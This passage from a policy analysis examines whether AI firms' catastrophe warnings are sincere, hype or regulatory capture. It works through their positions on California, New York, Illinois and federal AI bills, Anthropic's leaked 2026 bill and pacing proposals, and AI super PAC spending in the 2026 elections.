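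The wider collection behind this study shows a similar pattern. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* covers more than 950 documents gathered by a research centre at Georgetown University. Those documents gave the least coverage to the welfare and rights of AI systems, interactions between AI systems, and the devaluation of human work. A later MIT list adds environmental harm and the centralisation of power to the neglected subjects, and privacy to the well-covered ones.

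This evidence gives some support to critics who say that officials neglect labour and the environment. But the popular subjects are not about extinction. Privacy is a present harm, and a security flaw can be an everyday nuisance or a way for a terrorist to steal a dangerous model. The neglected subjects include some of the most speculative in the field as well as some of the most concrete, whereas they would mostly be present harms if talk of catastrophe had taken over federal policy.

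These counts have serious limitations. They combine six years of documents into single totals, so they can't be used to check whether attention to discrimination fell after the spring of 2023. The collection mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on civil rights, which probably makes present harms look more neglected than they are. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after a trial on six of them. It misunderstood at least one category, and MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that the figure for "governance failure" is unreliable.

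Funding is easier to track over time. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave another $1.1 million over two years, a higher annual rate. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So the warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and a few large gifts in 2023 are weak evidence about the years since.

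A better test would use a warning that nobody in government had planned for, such as Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Researchers could count congressional hearings, newspaper articles and new grants on each kind of harm in the months before and after it, and compare them with the same months in earlier years. They would also have to check which other subjects lost attention. If hearings on extinction replaced hearings on cryptocurrency, the distraction claim would be wrong, even though attention had moved.

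### Do warnings make AI seem worth buying?

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also bear on the claim that warnings advertise the product. Catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of doing damage, but for the claim to hold, people must also infer that AI can do useful work. The second study asked how powerful people thought AI was, and the answers are in the public data, though the article concentrates on distraction. None of the 19 outcomes in the three studies was about buying anything.

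An experiment on this would need people who buy AI, such as managers who choose software for their companies. Each participant would read the same description of a new model and its test results. Some would also read a warning from the model's maker that systems like it could one day kill everyone. Others would read the same warning from an independent scientist, a plain boast about the model's abilities, or nothing more. Participants would then divide a real budget between this model and a competitor's, and could keep some of the money.

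Comparing the maker's warning with the boast would show whether fear sells better than ordinary advertising, and comparing it with the scientist's warning would show whether the maker gains by seeming honest or careful. The money that managers kept would give some idea of how many customers the warning frightened away. The competitor's share would show how much a warning also helps companies that don't give one.

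## Which bills the firms supported and opposed

When a legislature takes up a bill, a company that warns of catastrophe has to decide whether to accept new duties, fines or lawsuits. Its decision is better evidence than an essay or an interview, because the bill might pass and bind the company. The hype accusation implies that the company will resist binding duties, while the capture accusation implies that it will support duties that burden its competitors more.

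A company's position on a bill can still be a poor guide to what it wants. It may endorse a bill it expects to pass anyway in order to earn goodwill, or oppose one that was going to fail. It may support a bill in return for amendments that weaken it. An executive who would like no rules at all may support a mild federal law to avoid a different law in every state.

| Firm or group | Measure | What it would do | Position | Explanations it fits |
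|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047, California, 2024 | Require safety plans and a means of shutting models down | Qualified support after amendments | Sincere warning, capture |
| Anthropic | Ten-year freeze, Congress, 2025 | Stop states from making AI laws | Opposed | Sincere warning, capture |
| Anthropic | SB 53, California, 2025 | Require published safety plans and incident reports | Endorsed | All, because the duty is light |
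| Anthropic | SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Limit liability for mass harm | Opposed | Sincere warning, capture |
| Anthropic | SB 3261, Illinois, 2026 | Require safety and child-protection plans | Supported | Sincere warning, capture |
| Anthropic | Senate bill, October 2026 | Give the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions | Objected to that power | A wish for weak enforcement |
| OpenAI | Safety laws in California and New York | Require published safety plans and incident reports | Said it had worked with lawmakers | All |
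| OpenAI | SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Limit liability for mass harm | Supported | Hype, self-serving dismissal |
| TechNet, a trade group | Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Require audits and freeze some state laws for three years | Welcomed national rules | All |

The table does not include Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Andreessen Horowitz, so the comparison is mainly between OpenAI and Anthropic. A trade group's statement is not enough to establish what each of the missing firms told lawmakers.

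### Disclosure laws in California and New York

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let California's attorney general sue them over catastrophes. On 21 August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning. Anthropic had helped bring about the amendments, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

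If the hype accusation were true, we would not expect even this much support for a binding law. But Anthropic accepted a version it had helped rewrite, and its letter was so guarded that it put little pressure on Newsom to sign.

A year later Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. In its endorsement, Anthropic approved of the bill's use of disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. A working group assembled by Newsom had already recommended this approach, so SB 53 had a better chance of becoming law than its predecessor.

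SB 53 requires so little that support for it reveals little about motives. Bullock (2026), of the legal research group LawAI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers the required subjects without explaining much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms despite Musk's warnings about superintelligence. The law did not exclude xAI or anyone else, and Anthropic was already publishing its own framework.

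New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties but also lets a state agency write more detailed rules. OpenAI has cited its work with lawmakers in both states as proof that it supports safety legislation. It did so in April 2026, after both laws had passed, when a journalist asked about a much less popular bill in Illinois.

### Liability for mass harm in Illinois

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, explains that the protection extended to cases in which a model helped somebody make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer that had published a safety plan would be liable only if it had caused the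 disaster "intentionally or recklessly", and the bill contained no means of enforcing the plan.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this set a very low standard, because a company's liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on its state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because it would give companies nearly complete protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. OpenAI replied that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

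SB 3444 would not have given OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic or Google, because it protected them too. It appealed to OpenAI because it would have reduced the damages the company might have to pay, as we would expect if OpenAI wanted to avoid binding duties. That support is also consistent with Altman believing the extinction statement he signed, since protection from lawsuits over mass deaths is worth most to a company that thinks its product might cause them. It suggests that OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to want protection from the resulting damages.

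Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic was arguing to remain open to the same lawsuits as its competitors, which is some evidence that its warnings are sincere. A critic could answer that a company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors would expect to gain from strict liability, because they would be sued more often. Opposing the bill also carried little risk, because the experts Munis consulted did not expect it to pass.

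Anthropic's preferred bill, SB 3261, is more informative about the distraction claim. It would have required developers to publish plans for both public safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. OpenAI's bill left out harm to children from chatbots, which is a present harm. If Anthropic were using warnings of catastrophe to distract lawmakers from present harms, it would have had little reason to support a bill that covered both. However, Anthropic may have expected OpenAI, with its huge consumer audience, to pay most of the damages.

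Illinois later adopted another bill, SB 315, which adds independent audits to the duties that California and New York impose. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. The same problem came up in Anthropic's draft in October.

### Overriding state law

The firms divide more clearly over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law, than over the state bills. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Bullock says the freeze would have replaced the state laws "with essentially nothing". A company that only wanted to avoid regulation should have welcomed it.

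Amodei argued against the ten-year freeze. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he said that ten years was too long for a technology that moved so fast, and that the freeze could leave nobody overseeing it. He asked instead for a federal rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish how they test them, reduce risks and decide on a release. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing such policies voluntarily. The rule would therefore have cost those three very little, while developers that published less would have had to publish more. This would have given Anthropic a small advantage over those rivals, but it could have saved much more by supporting the freeze.

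Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists many opponents of the freeze besides the company, including dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general, the House Freedom Caucus, and more than 140 civil society groups. According to Inside Privacy, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, at first agreed to a five-year version with exemptions for some state laws. The deal collapsed, and the Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

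The Great American AI Act was a harder test because it offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the terms. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and, every six months, hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million each per day. In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies build models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

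TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the prospect of clear national rules without "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, criticized the draft. Its director, Sacha Haworth, argued that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic would gain power because the federal rules required less oversight than existing state laws, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Haworth said the draft would turn the minimum standard set by the states into a federal maximum.

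Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed passing it as written. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody could be sure how broadly courts would read it. Bullock would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents with stronger federal rules on the same subjects.

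If a company's only complaint is that several states have similar but inconsistent rules, preemption that replaces each state rule with an equivalent federal one solves the problem. A company that wants Congress to override state rules without replacing them, or to replace strong rules with weaker ones, is looking for less regulation.

On 10 June, six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risk, as The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), released the same day, says that Congress should not override any state law unless federal rules at least match the strongest measures the company proposes, and that courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. It also says that complying with federal rules should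 not protect a company from lawsuits under state law, which is consistent with Anthropic's position in Illinois.

Amodei went further in an essay that accompanied the framework. He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. OpenAI's own federal proposal, published eight days earlier, did not let evaluators block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this difference as central.

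Judging by its record up to this point, Anthropic seemed to want binding rules and to be willing to follow them. It had usually asked for more regulation than OpenAI had, and it had resisted preemption when much of the industry wanted it. The main doubt was how much of this position Anthropic would keep once someone had to write the rules into law.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety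 backlash*)

If a model met all these conditions, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and argue the case itself. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluator who had examined the model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

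The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Under it, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model, nor could state legislatures or courts do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

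The draft was considerably weaker than the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |
| Evaluators | Publish standards, explore licensing, perhaps assign evaluators at random | Evaluators certify themselves and register with Commerce |
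| Power to block models | Several options, including an agency acting on an evaluator's findings | Commerce must prove its own case in court |
| Risk that justifies action | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | A foreseeable and imminent risk above fixed thresholds |
| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may write some rules | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

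The rule on evaluators is especially hard to explain as an oversight. In June Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and had suggested official ratings and random assignment as remedies. The October draft would have let a laboratory pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. It required evaluators to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Bullock predicted that without licences they would compete to be undemanding, as under the Illinois law.

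Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte had introduced in July and which grew out of the Great American AI Act. That bill also overrides state laws on frontier AI, but it requires evaluators to have a licence. Hashim preferred some parts of Anthropic's draft, including its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. Hashim's larger complaint was that the draft could not adapt. Because it would override state laws and Commerce could not set new standards, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter, even though Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

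### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a public statement that Mowshowitz reproduces and disputes. Cimino said a few congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas in legal form, and the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like in law. Some members of Congress will not vote for AI rules that leave the states free to add their own, so in Cimino's view a workable bill has to include some preemption.

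He conceded that the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved state liability law and protections for whistleblowers.

Cimino said the aim in blocking models was to let a court act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and to guard against abuse of a very large power. The thresholds came directly from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to revisit them. He also said that Commerce's new power would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

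California uses the same numbers for a different purpose, to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only if the danger met those numbers and was also imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for requiring a report can be much too high for letting the government act to prevent deaths.

Mowshowitz objected to the comparison with workplaces, arguing that their dangers are limited, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He therefore thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Even under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the company. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory might be the government's only source of information about what was happening there. He took the danger of political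 abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear abuse. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict foreigners' access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public and had no proper chance to defend itself. A company in that position might sincerely want strong rules and still insist that a judge apply them.

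This explains the wish for a court, which Anthropic had listed as an option before the order. It doesn't explain the rest of the draft. Licensing evaluators would not have given Commerce any power over a particular model, and a judge could protect Anthropic from a hostile official while still giving weight to an independent evaluator's findings. The June framework had suggested a compromise for emergencies, in which an agency's order would take effect at once but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

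### Capture or weak rules

The leaked draft does not fit Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet. Every frontier developer could afford an evaluator who needed no licence, and the obstacles to blocking a model would have protected OpenAI and xAI as much as Anthropic, so R in the earlier sum was close to zero. Anthropic stood to gain through C, because the draft would have replaced the state laws and spared it a regulator that could act quickly.

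The draft therefore supports a different charge, that the company wanted weak rules for itself and did not mind if its competitors benefited from them too. This is closer to what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. The draft might still count as regulatory capture under a broad definition, but it is the opposite of what the accelerationists allege, and repealing safety rules would not remedy it.

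Mowshowitz disputes the defense that the draft was a compromise Anthropic thought Congress might pass. He argues that people who circulate a bill show lawmakers what they want, and that the text becomes the starting point for bargaining. A company that wanted strong rules would normally start by asking for more than it expected to get, but Anthropic started with less than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

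A dispute in the Senate supports the same conclusion. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, had been working on an AI safety bill that congressional sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. About a week after the leak, sources told Punchbowl that the senators had been close to an agreement until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted the bill to make companies disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

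Disclosure would be a small burden for Anthropic, which already publishes a great deal, and a somewhat larger one for a more secretive rival such as xAI. An injunction could take Anthropic's best model off the market. The company's preferences on both points match its interests, but they also match a sincere view that the public should know more and that this administration should not have such a power. The report relies on anonymous sources, who may have had their own reasons to blame Anthropic for the delay.

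These episodes are hard to explain as one strategy. Anthropic opposed both a ten-year freeze that would have spared it state regulation and a liability shield that would have covered disasters it caused. But it was much more cautious about giving an official the power to switch off its product. It seems much more comfortable with liability and disclosure rules, which leave a company in charge of its decisions even if it has to pay for them later.

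### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, a month before the leak, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably.

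In November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. The outline is far stricter than the draft that had leaked six weeks earlier. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead.

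In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei is proposing to slow a race he is currently winning. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise the plan whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic would like the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

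Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have the force of law behind them. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron, its paying client. The objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against the November proposal, which would give the evaluators a basis in law, although the question of who pays them remains.

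Critics make two arguments about competition, which imply different behaviour by the firms. If slowing down would freeze Anthropic's lead, its competitors should object. If the leading American laboratories are forming a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less and face less pressure from each other, they should all support the plan and the outsiders should object. Altman, Musk and Hassabis run or represent Anthropic's main competitors, so their support counts against the first argument. It is compatible with the second, and also with the possibility that all of them are frightened. Their approval required little of them, since it did not commit them to stopping anything.

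A speed limit could even reduce the value of being ahead. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, and AI becomes so good at research that each model can produce its successor in a month. Anthropic would then be two generations ahead. If the law made every laboratory wait 90 days between generations, that lead would be less than one generation. A leader that expected its advantage to grow would give up a lot by accepting this rule, but one that expected a richer competitor such as Google to overtake it might welcome the delay.

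The cartel argument is most convincing where the plan affects companies that wouldn't be part of the agreement. American laboratories that slowed down would risk losing customers to Chinese developers of free models, so they would need to hold those developers back. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. He defends them as a way to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but they would also make a coordinated slowdown much less costly for Anthropic. Sacks called the November proposal "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Yet the plan also seeks a real agreement with China, which would give the slowdown a purpose that a cartel doesn't need.

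### A delay of six weeks

Amodei announced voluntary measures along with the November proposal. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

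The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essay. Nobody required Anthropic to wait, and its competitors could keep training. Members of a cartel would normally hold back only if the others did too, and a company trying to hype its products would want to release them. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models in the meantime. At the average rate of the first half of 2026, six weeks of revenue is about $3.8 billion. If the next model would have increased sales by a tenth, the delay would cost nearly $400 million in revenue, and perhaps more if customers left for a competitor.

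In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The small gain is not surprising, since other laboratories and Anthropic's own researchers are still working.

The estimate measures the benefit to everyone else, but a costly signal depends on what the sender gives up. Anthropic could lose hundreds of millions of dollars and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. A small benefit would be a good reason to doubt the delay as a safety policy, but it would not show that Amodei was pretending. It also supports his argument for legislation, because it suggests that one company achieves little by slowing down alone.

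The signal is uncertain for other reasons too. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway to prepare its computers or fix its security. The announcement also followed weeks of criticism over the leaked bill, when the company had a reputation to repair. And by Amodei's account, caution helps Anthropic recruit, which makes up for part of what the company loses by being cautious. He writes that many recruits have joined because of some responsible practice, and that competitors then become much more interested in copying it.

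The company is also trying its own 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI's capabilities. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests making compulsory.

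## Where the political money goes

In the 2026 elections, several people with large stakes in AI companies spent money to elect or defeat legislators who vote on AI bills. Groups concerned with AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI's president was among the largest donors on one side, and Anthropic and its chief executive gave to the other.

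### What the filings show

Most of the spending went through super PACs. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If a donor gives through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors, the public record shows only the nonprofit's name.

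The two large AI networks each combine a super PAC for each party with a nonprofit, as Citation Needed's *Networks* explains. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. Its rival, Public First, has Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that $15.4 million of this came from Public First Action. So outsiders cannot trace most of the money that Public First spent on Democrats.

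The networks also announce totals that nobody can check. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but the super PAC's own receipts for those months were about $50 million. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to the nonprofit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Meta |
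| Total the group announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 | |
| Money the public record can trace to named donors | About $76 million | About $4 million in super PAC filings, plus $20 million that Anthropic disclosed | $65 million in two committees |
| Spent on races | At least $37.6 million | At least $23.3 million | $1.9 million by June 2026 |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards and more transparency | Support for AI development, in state politics |

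The spending figures for the first two networks come from Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending. Those for Meta come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker with no named author. Meta's active committees spent on state races in Texas and Illinois, so the $79 million for congressional races does not include their spending. Two other Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were still dormant in June.

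### Executives and companies

Two investors and one married couple gave nearly all of Leading the Future's traceable money. Andreessen and his co-founder Horowitz together gave $50 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. At least a third of the money came from a company, although reporters usually treat these contributions as personal gifts. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the first quarter, records a single $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management and attributes half of it to each founder.

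OpenAI says that Brockman gave in a "personal capacity". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* raises some doubt about how separate the company is. It quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, as saying that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". It also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so no filing can show whether OpenAI funded it.

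Anthropic, as a company, gave $20 million to Public First Action on the condition that the group not use it to influence elections. Many people assumed the money would pay for election campaigns, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after journalists asked. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors thought the group had a rich company behind it. A restricted gift can also free other money for campaigning, if the group would otherwise have spent that money on public education.

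The gift was small for Anthropic, which took in that much revenue about every five hours in the first half of 2026. The personal gifts may have been a greater sacrifice. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Amodei gave the super PAC $1 million in the second quarter and that a member of Anthropic's technical staff gave $999,900. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave too, though the one from OpenAI gave only $5,000. These donors at least chose for themselves, and the OpenAI employee gave to the side opposing the company's president.

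### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in June would probably decide the seat.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million in his favour. Other groups that support AI safety rules brought the total on his side to about $19 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic's employees also gave $186,000 directly to his campaign. The law caps such gifts, so this sum required many donors.

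WYSU (2026) reported that an early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This is a familiar business complaint about inconsistent state laws. The advertisement did not claim that AI is harmless, or that Bores was helping Anthropic shut out competitors. Most of the 175 advertisements described in Chenoweth (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, do not discuss AI, so voters in many other races would not have learned from them that AI was the issue.

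Leading the Future campaigned against Bores even though it supports the RAISE Act. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that Bores had pushed for a stricter version, and that Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties before it became law. The network accepts the weaker law, so it does not oppose every safety rule, but it spent money against a candidate who wanted stricter ones, as the charge of self-serving dismissal predicts.

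The two networks' policies are closer than their spending suggests. Both support some safeguards, including some for children online, and they disagree mainly about preemption. Even there, Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. He told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Public First had spent $15 million supporting Bores. Leading the Future had campaigned against him, but his defeat did not give it a more sympathetic member of Congress.

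The advertisements' effect on the result is unclear. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support. The two leading candidates both wanted to regulate AI, so the primary could not serve as a referendum on the subject. Voters also had other concerns. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues.

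Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. Legislators in other states now know that writing a strict AI bill can attract $8 million of hostile advertising and a larger sum in support. If the threat of hostile advertising works, fewer legislators will sponsor such bills, even where neither network spends anything. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many strict bills legislators introduced, and how many sponsors dropped out, before and after the primary.

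### The November results

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and Public First's only losing candidate had been Bores. These records are less impressive than they look, because a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future modelled itself on the cryptocurrency network Fairshake. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

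The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table shows how some of the candidates they supported or opposed did in November.

| Seat | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, with an allied super PAC | | Graham lost |
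| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
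| Alabama, 2nd district | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost |

Every loser named in the table was a Republican, in a year when Democrats did well across the country. The results are therefore weak evidence of which view of AI voters preferred, though they do suggest that the industry's support could be a burden. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and on election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

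One advertisement in the Kansas Senate race resembled the capture accusation, but it blamed politicians instead of companies. In it, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that the group's candidate lost.

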